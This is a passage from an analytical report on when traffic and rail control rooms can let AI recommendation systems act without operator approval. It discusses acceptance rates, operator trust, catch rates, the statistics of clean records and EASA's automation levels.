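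By March 2026 the system covered four regions: the Frankfurt area, Munich to Lindau, Stuttgart to Plochingen, and lines in North Rhine-Westphalia. Berlin was no longer included, and Richta's slides had already marked its pilot as finished without giving a reason. Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB* reports that the system still only advises and staff make the final decision. After more than five years, the company has extended the system to more areas and types of traffic but has not let it carry out any recommendations itself.

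### What a 70 percent acceptance rate means

The slides report one set of results, on recommendations about merging trains around Frankfurt. Staff followed 7,183 of these recommendations and did not follow 3,048, an acceptance rate of about 70 percent. Trains that ran as ADA-PMB proposed gained an average of about 100 seconds against their timetable. The effect varied widely by location. It was largest at Hanau West and weak at Frankfurt's main station, where many journeys begin or end.

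These figures are encouraging about the quality of the advice, although dispatchers may have followed it mostly where the benefit was obvious. They are much weaker evidence about whether dispatchers learned when to trust it. DB InfraGO has published no reasons for the 3,048 cases, no estimate of how many recommendations were bad, and no comparison between a dispatcher's first and twelfth months. Some of the 3,048 may be sound decisions by dispatchers who knew something the software didn't, and others may be good advice that nobody had time to phone through. The 7,183 are also ambiguous. If the analysts counted a recommendation as followed whenever the trains ran in the proposed order, the 7,183 include cases where the dispatcher would have chosen that order anyway, perhaps without looking at the screen.

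The company plans to put recommendations into the main control system by the end of 2027. A dispatcher will click on a warning symbol, see the proposed change and accept or reject it. The signaller will then receive it and can also accept or reject it, so the two need to speak only if they disagree. This should produce a far better record of who rejected what. It will probably also raise the acceptance rate, because a click takes less effort than a phone call, even if neither the recommendations nor the dispatchers' trust in them changes.

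### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes an experiment on how far air traffic controllers' acceptance of advice reflects its quality, which Westin first published with Brian Hilburn and Clark Borst in 2014. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland, most with only a few years' experience, solved conflicts between aircraft in a simulator. About three weeks later they met the same conflicts again, with the map rotated and the waypoints renamed to disguise them. This time a supposed automated aid proposed a solution, which was the controller's own earlier one in half of the cases and a colleague's different but safe one in the rest.

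Controllers did not recognise the replays, and accepted 75.0 percent of their own solutions and 56.6 percent of their colleagues'. They rejected 64 of their own 256 solutions, although TU Delft's project page, *MUFASA 2*, gives the number as 61.

All the proposed solutions were workable, so controllers weren't catching dangerous errors when they rejected one. Even an aid that copied each controller perfectly would have had only 75 percent of its solutions accepted. Frankfurt's 70 percent acceptance rate is therefore compatible with very good advice, and the other 30 percent shouldn't be read as the software's error rate. An agency that required 95 percent acceptance before automating an action might be asking for more consistency than its operators show in their own decisions.

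Controllers also accepted more proposals in complex traffic (74.6 percent) than in simple traffic (57.0 percent), and they answered slightly faster. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the proposals. In Germany, however, stress seems to have led dispatchers to use fewer recommendations. The simplest explanation is that the controllers could accept with one click, whereas the dispatchers had to make a phone call. If so, busy people chose whatever took less effort, and a control room could mistake the resulting rise or fall in acceptance for a change in trust.

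The experiment also compared consent, where a proposal lapsed after 15 seconds without an answer, with veto, where it took effect. The researchers found no difference in the results, because controllers usually answered within five or six seconds and seldom let the time run out. The two modes are almost the same for an operator who is paying attention, so practice in one might prepare her well for the other. The simulation did not test what happens when an operator is distracted, for example by a phone call.

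Participants in the Irish experiment may have rejected their own solutions because they had thought of something better, distrusted advice from a machine, or made a different choice on a different day. Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested these possibilities in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015) with 14 Swedish controllers, who solved the same conflict four times. Most were consistent in their general approach, such as sending one aircraft behind the other, but varied in details such as which aircraft to turn. That variation could explain many of the rejections.

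To test for distrust of machines, the researchers told five experienced controllers that some proposals came from a colleague and others from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 proposals, whatever the supposed source. Two of them said afterwards that they had accepted advice they disagreed with, and one commented that he had no reason to distrust the advice. Five people are too few to settle whether controllers are biased against machines, but the result suggests that a high acceptance rate can look like confidence in the system when some controllers are just going along with it.

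Westin and colleagues also point out that controllers may not trust a system until they have used it, and may not use it until they trust it. They suggest starting with advice that resembles each controller's own style and moving gradually towards better solutions. This might well get a new system accepted, but Westin's thesis warns that such a system can influence trust independently of how well it performs. An operator who approves plans because they look like her own is learning that the system resembles her. If it misses the same things she does, she will approve the resulting mistakes with particular confidence.

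### Understanding the system

British signallers have decades of experience with a more automated arrangement. Automatic Route Setting (ARS) sets routes for trains according to the timetable and decides which late train goes first. It acts without approval and doesn't show which route it will set next. A signaller who disagrees must set another route before ARS acts, or switch ARS off for part of the track.

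Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 signallers in four centres for 90 minutes at a time, noting every five seconds what each was doing. All had worked with ARS for at least five years. They spent between 1 and 19 percent of their time intervening, and this share varied even between signallers who handled nearly identical traffic at the same workstation. One signaller, observed on two trouble-free days, intervened much more on one than on the other.

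In a questionnaire, signallers who intervened less were more likely to say that they trusted ARS and understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. Ratings of its competence did not differ between the groups. This surprised the researchers, because laboratory studies had mostly found that trust depends on how well a system performs. They suggest that understanding matters more in real control rooms, where equipment is usually reliable and staff are well trained.

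The sample was small, and with 19 statements and three kinds of activity to compare, chance alone would produce about three significant differences. The researchers found nine, so the pattern is probably real, but any single result could be due to chance. Cause and effect are also unclear. Signallers may leave ARS alone because they understand it, or feel that they understand it because they rarely look closely. The researchers did not test signallers' knowledge or assess whether their interventions helped, so those who intervened least could have been the best calibrated or the most complacent.

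Even so, the answers suggest that experience alone is not enough. After five years or more with ARS, signallers still differed widely in how well they thought they could predict it, and they were least sure why it made its decisions. In confirmation mode, the operator sees each decision before it takes effect and can compare it with her own, so she may learn what the system tends to do much faster than an ARS signaller could. But an accept button does not give her the information she needs to learn why it does so.

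### Explanations and personalised advice

Explanations could help operators judge when to trust a recommendation, but trials with air traffic controllers have had mixed results. Westin, Borst and colleagues ran simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden for *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. Some advice imitated the individual controller, some the group, and some came from an algorithm that minimised detours while keeping aircraft apart. Controllers saw the proposed heading alone, with a diagram of the safe and unsafe directions, or with both the diagram and a written explanation that included the intended distance between the aircraft.

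Personalised advice did well in the Swedish trials, but in one of the two Italian scenarios controllers preferred the algorithm's solution and rated it as closer to what they would have done themselves. The researchers had only six examples of how each controller solved a given conflict, and most controllers varied too much for six examples to define a style. To personalise advice, a control room would need far more data on each controller. It would also have to handle shift changes, when a controller takes over traffic that software has arranged to suit someone else.

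More explanation did not generally increase acceptance, and responses tended slightly towards less acceptance. The effect seemed to depend on how far apart each controller preferred to keep aircraft. When the screen showed the algorithm's target distance between two aircraft, controllers who preferred a similar distance responded as favourably as before or more so. Those who preferred a different distance mostly responded less favourably and changed the advice more. The researchers conclude that explanations should help people make an informed decision and need not make them agree.

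This result is better for calibrated trust than a uniform rise in acceptance would have been. An explanation is useful if it helps the operator approve the right plans and reject the wrong ones. The trial shows only part of this, because the controllers were applying their own preferences to safe advice. It did not test whether a good explanation would help them catch faulty advice.

Other studies suggest that operators do not always want or need explanations. Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, tested three levels of explanation with ten expert controllers and eleven students, and concluded that an explanation is not always necessary. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025), a preliminary study, found that controllers were less likely to look for an explanation when the AI's advice matched their own approach. This saves time,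 but controllers then learn little from the cases where they agree with the AI, which may be most cases. An operator can approve many plans without realizing that the software reached them in a different way, and discover this only when the difference leads to a different plan.

### Trust after a visible error

Operators may learn most from the system's mistakes. Laboratory research reviewed by Balfe and colleagues suggests that people do not adjust their trust in proportion to the harm an error causes. A small error can greatly reduce trust even if it does not affect the outcome, and larger errors reduce it further, but by progressively smaller amounts. People who expected the most from automation lose the most trust when it fails. If operators are told before they start confirming recommendations that the system is nearly perfect, the first silly recommendation could do lasting damage to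 their trust.

People's trust in automation lasts better if they know why it might go wrong. An operator who knows that a diversion tool has no data from beyond the last working detector can attribute a bad detour to that limit. Otherwise, she may conclude that the whole system is unreliable. People may also keep using automation they distrust. In simulations of a pasteurisation plant, participants relied on unreliable automation during faults they could not manage by hand.

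Akash and colleagues turned this process into a mathematical model. Trust is either high or low, and nobody can observe it directly. The chance that it changes depends on its current level, on whether the last recommendation was reliable or faulty, and on how much information the system shows. The only visible sign is whether the person complies:

last experience and information shown → trust → chance of complying

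They collected data with a game in which a robot advises people searching buildings for gunmen. Searching in light armour takes 3 seconds, but meeting a gunman costs another 20. Heavy armour is safe and takes 7 seconds. If *p* is the chance that a building the robot calls safe contains a gunman, light armour is quicker on average when

3 + 20*p* < 7

or when *p* is below 20 percent. A player should therefore follow a robot whose "safe" reports are wrong one time in ten, and ignore one that is wrong one time in three. The right amount of trust depends on what an error costs as well as on how often it happens.

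The model represents trust as a single level, which is too simple for a control room. Suppose a tool makes 99 good recommendations on ordinary weekdays and then a bad one on its first concert night. Its overall record falls only from 100 to 99 percent, but its record for concerts is zero out of one. A calibrated operator would become much more careful about concerts and change little else. To do so, she has to recognise that the concert caused the error, and a log that records only "rejected" will not help her.

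The operator also has to notice the error. When a train waits at a junction for two minutes longer than necessary, nobody may realise that the recommendation caused the delay. Unless someone tells operators how approved plans turned out, they will learn mainly from the few obvious failures. After engineers fix a weakness, an operator who learned to watch for it will still check for a fault that no longer exists, and the new version may have faults she has never seen.

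Repeated small faults can also lead operators to reject a system. The Federal Highway Administration warned that plans that broke agreements between agencies could have this effect on the Dallas coordinators. The team's quick repairs in Berlin probably helped prevent rejection there. Neither case includes measurements of trust before and after the faults, so nobody knows how long trust took to recover or whether it returned to the right level.

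### From routine traffic to rare events

Operators gain experience with routine traffic far faster than with emergencies. Suppose an operator sees 1,000 recommendations in ordinary traffic, of which 10 are wrong, and 10 during major disruption, of which 4 are wrong. The system has been right 98.6 percent of the time overall but only 60 percent of the time during major disruption. If the operator goes by her general impression, she will trust the system far too much when a major disruption occurs.

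The British signallers, by contrast, all agreed that ARS performs well in normal running, and they strongly disagreed that it performs well under disruption. Balfe and colleagues suggest that signallers may learn which situations to leave to ARS and take over in the others. This looks like calibrated trust, although the researchers recorded opinions and did not compare them with how ARS performed. These signallers had years to see disruptions while ARS acted on its own, whereas a six-month period of confirmation might include one major disruption or none.

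In Germany, dispatchers leave more recommendations unused when there are many conflicts at once, so they get the least practice in following the system's advice when traffic is worst. Even after a long and successful period in confirmation mode, most of that practice could have come from quiet days. Simulated disruptions would help make up for this, as long as the advice was wrong in some of them.

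### The missing measurement

None of the available studies shows that a period of confirming recommendations makes operators better at telling good ones from bad ones. Operators can learn to trust a system in some situations and not in others, as the British signallers seem to have done, but that took years and depended on more than approving recommendations. Confirming also becomes a habit for at least some people, since two of the five experienced Swedish controllers approved advice they did not agree with.

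To find out, a control room would need to measure the same operators at the start of confirmation mode and again after several months. It would record how many good and how many bad recommendations each of them approved, separately for routine traffic and disruption. The useful quantity is

discrimination = share of good recommendations approved − share of bad recommendations approved

The two dispatchers each approved 700 of 1,000 recommendations, but the one who chose no better than chance scores 0, while the other scores about 63 percentage points. If confirming teaches calibrated trust, the score should rise over the months, but if it teaches habit, the score will fall towards zero while the acceptance rate climbs.

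The hard part is deciding which recommendations were bad without relying on the operators' own verdicts. Experts could review a sample afterwards without seeing what the operator chose, and a simulator could present the same planted errors to newcomers and experienced users. DB InfraGO will soon be well placed to try this, because its new screens will record each acceptance and rejection. It would have to give up some of the current anonymity of dispatchers' feedback or use codes in place of names. Staff would also need to be sure that managers wouldn't use the scores against them.

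## What evidence should allow a system to move to the next stage?

A manager who wants to drop the approval step could cite operators' trust in the system, its measured performance, or formal assurance, which is a documented case that the developers designed and tested it properly for the job. These kinds of evidence can conflict. Operators may like a diversion tool that has never been used during a flood, and they may ignore a carefully assured one because its screens are slow.

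Trust is the weakest of these grounds. Nobody has yet shown that operators' trust closely follows a system's errors, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of how often the software is wrong. Trust still matters because operators who distrust a system will keep cancelling its good actions. A control room should check trust before the change, but base the decision on performance and assurance.

### Six criteria for choosing a level

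In a 2000 paper, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided automation into four functions and proposed criteria for deciding how far to automate each one. A designer picks a provisional level and considers how that level would affect the people using the system, then how reliable the software is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be, and adjusts the level to suit.

The first four criteria are mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill. Automation should reduce workload, but a system that is awkward to start or correct can add to it. People are less aware of changes they don't make themselves, so an operator may not know which signs the software has altered. She may also stop checking software that is nearly always right. A dispatcher who no longer reorders trains herself gets slower at it.

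A control room can measure all four. It could time how long operators spend on each incident, pause a simulation and ask them which messages the signs are showing, plant errors to see who notices, and have operators draw up a plan with the software switched off. It needs to do this both before and after the change to compare the results.

The remaining criteria are reliability and the harm that errors cause. Risk is the probability of an error multiplied by its harm. A ramp meter that is wrong one time in 100 may therefore pose less risk than a diversion tool that is wrong one time in 10,000.

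High reliability does not make up for poor results on the first four criteria if the operator has to take over when the software fails. Loss of skill matters much less where nobody has to take over, as with a ramp meter that can fall back on a fixed rate. The paper sets no thresholds for the criteria, so two control rooms could apply all six and choose different levels of automation.

### Europe's levels for aviation AI

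The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, has turned some of these concerns into detailed guidance. Its concept paper of March 2024, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, starts from the same four functions and adds the idea of authority, meaning the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. EASA uses it to distinguish six levels:

| Level | What the AI does | Operator's authority |
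|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the operator choose an action | Full |
| 2A | Carries out actions, and may select them, while the operator can check every decision and intervene | Full |
| 2B | Makes and carries out some decisions fairly independently, while the operator follows events and can intervene | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, while the operator can override it for safety after an alert | Limited |
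| 3B | Decides and acts with no operator involved | None |

After a motorway crash, a 1A system would forecast the queue. A 1B system would propose a diversion and leave the operator to change the signs. A 2A system would change the signs itself, for example after the operator approved. A 2B system would start some diversions by itself while the operator watched, and the two could change how they divided the work as the incident went on. At 3A the operator would get involved only if alerted to a problem, and at 3B there would be no operator to alert. EASA has since added a level 0 for software that processes information in the background without interacting directly with an operator.

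By these definitions, the German dispatchers who telephone a recommendation to a signaller are using a 1B system. San Diego's software was closer to 2A even when operators approved every plan, because it sent the commands to the signals itself. Veto mode is harder to place. One of EASA's examples at 2A is an automatic landing that the pilot can abandon, which is much like a veto. But a system that acts when nobody answers is deciding without approval, which suggests 2B under EASA's definition of authority. EASA advises applicants who are in doubt to assume the higher level. Its levels therefore do not clearly mark the change that matters most in a traffic control room, from waiting for an operator's approval to acting unless the operator objects.

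EASA relates the levels to the staged approach most companies are planning, from assistance through teamwork to autonomy. However, it classifies a system by its highest capability, even when the system is working in a more limited way, so good performance does not move a system up a level. A supplier that builds in an automatic mode for later use would seem to need the evidence for that mode at the start, even if the control room plans to leave it switched off for two years.

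### What formal assurance adds

The evidence EASA expects also depends on how much damage a failure could do. Air traffic software has four assurance levels, with level 1 the most demanding. EASA will at first accept models trained on labelled examples only at levels 3 and 4, and models that find patterns in unlabelled data only at level 4. Under these limits, a model that helps to plan tomorrow's flights has a much better chance of approval than one that keeps aircraft apart. EASA plans to revisit the limits as experience grows.

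Developers of ordinary software can trace each piece of code to a written requirement. A learned model has no line of code that keeps lorries away from a low bridge, so EASA asks for "learning assurance". Developers must show that their data are correct, complete and representative, and that the model performs well on data not used in training and under all foreseeable conditions. They must also define the model's operating envelope. The resulting risk should be no higher than that of an equivalent traditional system.

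*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, links the evidence an AI tool needs to how its output is checked. If someone fully and independently verifies the output, the tool may not need formal qualification. If people rely on the output without such verification, the tool needs qualification to a degree that matches the risk. The same reasoning applies to a traffic control room. Weaker evidence was acceptable because operators checked each plan before approving it, so removing the approval step means the system needs stronger evidence. If operators were already approving plans without looking at them, the system needed that stronger evidence from the start.

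Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues argue in *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation* that safety depends on the people, procedures and conditions around an AI component as well as on the component itself. Assuring the software is therefore not enough to show that the whole arrangement is safe. The usual assurance methods trace how failures of individual parts lead to accidents, and the paper points out that they deal poorly with procedures, human performance and changing situations. A diversion tool can do harm even when every part works, for instance by starting a countdown while the only operator is on the phone. The same software might be ready for veto mode on a day shift with three operators but not on a night shift with one.

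Much of this is still guidance. On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules, which cover systems that assist people or work with them, and it expects the rules to maintain the current level of safety. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period had closed by September 2026 but EASA had not yet responded. A second proposal will adapt the framework to the separate fields of aviation. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) said it was planned for 2026. In June 2026 EASA also released a draft third issue of its concept paper that extends the guidance to level 3, including operations with no human present (EASA, 2026). An air traffic agency choosing a system today can see what kinds of evidence the regulator will want, though the final requirements could still change.

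### What the acceptance rate leaves out

Of the performance figures a control room might use, the acceptance rate is the easiest to collect, but operators with the same rate can have very different catch rates, as the two dispatchers did. The difference becomes important when the approval step goes. Imagine that 20 of 1,000 recommendations are bad and that two operators each reject 50:

| | Bad ones rejected | Good ones rejected | Bad ones approved |
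|---|---|---|---|
| First operator | 18 | 32 | 2 |
| Second operator | 1 | 49 | 19 |

A rule that allowed the next stage at 95 percent acceptance would treat them the same. It would also give managers keen to automate a reason to discourage rejections.

The acceptance rate also cannot show what automation would change. Removing the first operator's approval step would raise the number of bad plans that take effect from 2 to 20. Removing the second's would raise it only from 19 to 20, because she catches only one of the 20. The control room therefore has to measure both the system's error rate and the share of errors that operators catch.

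Even 1,000 recommendations give only a rough idea of the catch rate, because so few of them are bad. Catching 18 of 20 bad recommendations is consistent with a long-run catch rate anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent. Planting errors can narrow that range much sooner than waiting for real ones.

### Clean records under confirmation

A good safety record in confirmation mode reflects the software and the operators together. If *b* is the share of recommendations that are bad and *c* is the catch rate, as in the earlier comparison of harm and waiting, then the share that are both bad and carried out is

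*b* × (1 − *c*) with approval, and up to *b* without it

If one recommendation in 500 is bad and operators catch 90 percent of the bad ones, 2 bad plans take effect for every 10,000 recommendations. Without operator approval, that number could rise to 20. It would be somewhat lower in veto mode if operators still stopped a few bad plans, but the control room should not count on this until it has tested how many they stop.

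The better operators are at catching the system's errors, the better its record looks. If they catch 90 percent of the errors, only a tenth appear in the record. At 20 recommendations a day, this system would produce about one bad recommendation in its first month, and there would be an 89 percent chance that none took effect. The manager would probably see no errors that month and could easily credit the software for her staff's work.

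To avoid this, reviewers should judge recommendations as the system issued them, before any operator stepped in. They would check every rejection and a random sample of approvals. They also need to define "bad" beforehand. A diversion that was reasonable at 17:13 may turn out badly because of a second crash at 17:20, and reviewers who know about that crash will be tempted to mark the diversion as an error. They should count dangerous recommendations separately from those that merely cause delay, because the two need very different limits.

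### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose that reviewers find no bad recommendations at all. The true rate could still be above zero, and a simple calculation gives an upper limit. If each recommendation has a probability *p* of being bad, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, a clean run of that length would happen less than 5 percent of the time, so they say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*.

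Even if all 180 of the reroutings in SMART's first results were sound, the rule would only put the error rate below 1.7 percent. Lower limits take far more cases:

| Upper limit on the error rate | Clean cases needed | Time at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 4 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 411 years |

One bad case raises the requirement by more than half, to about 47,000 cases for a limit of 1 in 10,000.

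How low the limit has to be depends on the action. Approval is worth having as long as *b* × *c* × *H* is greater than *w*, where *H* is the average harm from a bad plan and *w* the cost of waiting. Combining this with the rule of three gives the number of clean cases that would justify dropping approval:

*n* = 3 × *c* × *H* ÷ *w*

With a catch rate of 90 percent and a wait that adds 10 vehicle-hours of delay, the control room needs 540 clean cases if a bad plan is a clumsy detour that wastes 2,000 vehicle-hours. At 20 cases a day, that takes about four weeks. If the average bad plan does harm equivalent to 200,000 vehicle-hours, the control room needs 54,000 clean cases, which would take more than seven years. A few months of measured performance could therefore be enough for routine signal timings. For actions that might kill someone, a live record would take too long to accumulate, so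 the control room has to rely on assurance and on a protection layer that blocks the worst outcomes.

The rule also assumes that the control room fixes the test in advance. If the team restarts the count after every error, any system will eventually pass, however poor it is. Software that is wrong one time in 100 will take about 1,900 recommendations on average to produce 300 correct ones in a row, or a little over three months at 20 a day. A run obtained this way is therefore very weak evidence that the system is reliable.

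### Rare conditions, shared causes and updates

A long record may include very few cases from the conditions that matter most. Of 30,000 clean cases, perhaps 60 happened in snow. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 1 in 10,000 overall, but 3 in 60, or 5 percent, in snow. A control room that has 12 full motorway closures a year would need 25 years to collect 300 of them. It can test such conditions in simulation, or leave them out of the operating envelope and keep requiring approval for them. Approving a dozen plans a year takes operators little time.

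Cases are also seldom independent. San Diego's software once drew up plans ten times in two hours for a single incident. If a broken detector makes one of those plans bad, it will probably spoil the rest, and if the data are sound, all ten may be fine. Ten clean results then amount to little more than one. Survey statisticians use a correction for this:

effective number of cases = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

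Here *m* is the number of recommendations per incident and *r* measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten recommendations per incident and *r* at 0.5, 30,000 cases provide only as much evidence as about 5,500 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,800. The cautious choice is to count incidents instead of recommendations. Even incidents may not be independent, because a single storm may cause 40 crashes in one afternoon, and the recommendations for all of them depend on the same weather feed.

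After an update, the old record may no longer apply. If a supplier releases a new model every three months, each version handles about 1,800 cases at 20 a day. The lowest error rate that live traffic can demonstrate for any version is then 1 in 600, however many years the programme has been running. Small changes to a learned model can matter a great deal, because retraining it to handle concerts better may also change what it does on ordinary weekdays.

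Collecting all the evidence again for every new version would be wasteful, though. Engineers can run the new version on all the recorded cases and compare its recommendations with the old ones. If 29,700 out of 30,000 are identical, reviewers need to examine only the 300 that differ. This is a good reason to store the data behind every recommendation along with the recommendation itself. The comparison does not cover situations missing from the recordings, and a new junction or six months of roadworks can make old records less relevant even if the software stays the same.

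### From replay to bounded use

A control room can collect much of this evidence before any driver sees a recommendation. *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes four steps, in order, for traffic systems based on large language models, the technology behind chatbots: controlled replay, stress-tested simulation, shadow operation, and bounded use under supervision.

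In replay, the software receives recorded data as if they were live. Engineers can run years of crashes in a few days and repeat any of them. They should hold back some roads and some months from training, since a model may do well on a junction merely because it was trained on data from that junction. They also have to check whole answers. In one test of route-planning assistants that Li and colleagues describe, the software delivered an answer 84 percent of the time, but only 69 percent of its final plans were valid. A basic limit of replay is that recorded traffic cannot respond to a recommendation, so the recorded cars stay on the motorway even if the software proposes a diversion.

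Simulated traffic does respond to the system's decisions, and engineers can worsen the conditions by removing a camera, feeding in an old report or making two sources contradict each other. They can also check whether the software might miss deadlines. One experimental signal controller took between 9.35 and 11.48 seconds to reach a decision, within a 13-second window. That left less than two seconds to spare at the slowest site, and nobody measured how often the controller would exceed the window. At one simulated junction, the same controller cut the average wait for emergency vehicles to 7.48 seconds, compared with 22.04 for a rival method. However, ordinary traffic took longer to get through, and a single overall score could have hidden either result.

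Simulations reflect their builders' assumptions. If the simulated drivers obey every sign, a diversion that real drivers would ignore will look excellent. Shadow mode is the first test on live data, including its gaps and delays, and the cleanest way to measure *b*, because no operator filters the results. EASA seems to be moving towards giving shadow mode a formal role. The draft third issue of its concept paper would let developers gather real-world experience through shadow operations, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an outside summary of the draft.

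The main difficulty in shadow mode is judging recommendations that nobody carried out. Comparing them with what the operator did is a start, but a difference may mean the operator was wrong or both plans were good. Reviewers could judge the two plans without knowing which came from the software. They also have to check some cases where the plans agree, since both can be wrong.

Sampling limits what reviewers can conclude. Suppose the software matches the operator in 2,700 of 3,000 cases. Reviewers examine all 300 differences and a random 300 of the matches, and find nothing wrong. By the rule of three, which gives a 95 percent confidence bound, up to 1 percent of the matches, or 27 recommendations, could still be bad. If the control room wants a lower limit, it needs more matches reviewed.

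The control room has to use the system to see how drivers and operators react, starting in a few places, at certain hours and with a short list of actions. Confirmation mode is one form of this limited use and lets engineers measure the catch rate on live traffic.

Li and colleagues reviewed 127 reports on language models in traffic management and public transport. They classed 97 as tests on recorded data or in simulation, only one as a live pilot, and none as sustained routine operation. The pilot covered ten junctions during weekday evening peaks for six weeks, alternating weekly between AI and manual control. Experts approved the AI's routine plans. The average queue was about 9 percent shorter under the AI than under manual control (31.3 versus 34.5), although the pilot's developers did not state the unit.

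Alternating weeks is a sensible design that other control rooms could copy, because it compares the software with what staff would have done otherwise, but six weeks is a short trial. Each method had only about 15 evenings, and the developers did not check whether traffic was equally heavy in both sets of weeks. A school holiday could account for much of a 9 percent difference. Since experts approved the plans, the result reflects the combined performance of the AI and the experts, and would not by itself justify removing the experts.

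### Numerical thresholds and stopped vehicles in England

The outline by Li and colleagues gives the order of the steps but not the results a system must achieve to move from one to the next. No agency running the control-room systems described so far appears to have published an error rate low enough for it to stop requiring human approval. San Diego scheduled its changes by month, and Europe's roadmap for air traffic schedules its targets by year. The German dispatching system's 10 percent limit only screens out poor plans before dispatchers see them.

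The closest thing to a public threshold is on England's motorways. National Highways, the company that runs them, uses radar to find stopped vehicles on stretches with no permanent hard shoulder, where a broken-down car may be standing in a live lane. It requires the system to detect at least 80 percent of stopped vehicles, to do so within 20 seconds, and to keep false alerts to no more than 15 percent of all alerts. An alert can automatically display "report of obstruction" on the signs. An operator then checks the cameras and decides whether to close the lane with a red X.

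For every 100 vehicles that stop, a system that only just met these requirements would find 80, miss 20 and raise about 14 false alerts. That is probably good enough for the warning. A false warning makes drivers slightly more careful for no reason, and a missed vehicle leaves them no worse off than they were without radar, provided that operators keep watching the cameras. The same requirements would be too weak for closing lanes automatically, because about one closure in seven would be unnecessary, and drivers who repeatedly found the lane empty might stop obeying the red X.

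Because the requirements were numerical, outsiders could see when the system missed them. In 2022 the Office of Rail and Road, the regulator that monitors National Highways, found that stopped-vehicle detection was falling short. A year later it reported that performance had improved to the required level. If the company had promised only "reliable" detection, the regulator would have found it much harder to show a problem.

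Operators can identify false alerts by looking at a camera each time the radar raises an alert. Vehicles that the radar misses produce no alert to check, so the company needs another source to find them, such as test vehicles or patrol records. Similarly, reviewing every traffic recommendation the system made will not reveal crashes for which it should have made one but didn't.

### Sample criteria for one action

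The table below shows a possible set of thresholds. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any agency. In this example, a control room wants to move a modest action from confirmation mode to veto mode. After an operator has confirmed a crash and approved the diversion, the system lengthens the green lights along an agreed detour for up to 30 minutes.

| Subject | Sample requirement |
|---|---|
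| Error rate | No bad recommendations in 600 separate incidents, judged before any operator acted |
| Dangerous errors | No plan that backs a queue onto the motorway in 3,000 varied simulations, and conflict monitors working at every junction |
| Rare conditions | 100 clean simulated cases each for snow, event traffic and failed detectors; approval still required for any condition that falls short |
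| Benefit | Less delay than under the operators' own timings, over at least 12 alternating weeks with similar traffic |
| Catch rate | Operators stop at least 45 of 50 planted errors in a simulator that runs the veto countdown |
| Situation awareness | Operators correctly name the junctions the system has changed in 9 of 10 spot checks |
| Workload | No increase in the time operators spend on each incident |
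| Skill | Every operator can set the timings by hand within five minutes |
| Updates | Each new version replays all recorded incidents, and reviewers approve every recommendation that changes |

The first requirement limits the error rate to 0.5 percent. At three crashes a day, meeting it would take six to seven months. That is reasonable for an action whose mistakes mostly cause queues, but a diversion would need many more cases. The simulator test uses the veto countdown because operators who catch errors when they must approve a plan may miss the same errors when the plan proceeds unless they veto it.

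Requiring no errors can fail a good system. A system that is wrong once in 1,000 incidents on average has an error rate one-fifth of the 0.5 percent limit, but it would still have a 45 percent chance of failing the test. The control room could instead allow one bad recommendation in 950 incidents. This would test for the same limit, and the same system would pass about three times in four, but the result would take nearly four months longer. Either test is reasonable, but the control room has to choose before the counting starts, because after the first error people could favor the test that gives the result they want.

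## What must change when the system starts to act without approval

Removing the approval step also removes other work that operators do while reviewing a plan. An operator asked to approve a diversion may notice that lorries cannot fit under a bridge on the route, phone a city about its traffic signals, or stop the plan by not answering. If the system acts alone, equipment and written rules have to do all of this, but the control room may never have listed what its operators were checking.

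### Handing over part of the work

A control room can start by letting the system act without approval only for one type of action, in one place, in light traffic or at certain hours. These limits make up the operating envelope. An envelope for traffic signals might allow the system to lengthen green lights on an agreed detour by up to 20 seconds between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., as long as every detector on the detour is working, no snow is falling and no other plan is running nearby. Software can check each of these conditions, but it could not check for "normal traffic" unless engineers first defined the term in numbers.

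The limits can conflict. Light night traffic is easier for software to manage, but night shifts also have the fewest people to take over if something goes wrong. The envelope should therefore depend on both the traffic and the number of operators on duty. It should also limit how much the system may change at once, because ten junctions that each hold a green light for 20 more seconds could together push a queue back onto the motorway.

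Automating gradually can make it harder for the operator to know which actions the system is handling. With three types of action, four districts and different rules for day and night, there are 24 combinations to keep track of. In *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, a European study of automatic train operation, Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) warn that a poor display can leave train drivers unsure whether the train is in automatic or manual mode. A mix of modes in a control room could cause the same confusion. A few simple boundaries are safer than many finely tuned ones, even if some actions continue to require approval for longer than necessary.

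### How long a veto should last

Veto mode looks like a half-step because the operator can still refuse. But she has to finish checking before the countdown ends. If reviews take a median of 40 seconds, at least half of them take 40 seconds or more, so a 30-second window leaves at least half unfinished. The operator may also be on the phone when a recommendation appears. If she stops only the plans she has finished checking, then roughly

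catch rate under veto = catch rate of finished reviews × share finished in time × share of time she is free

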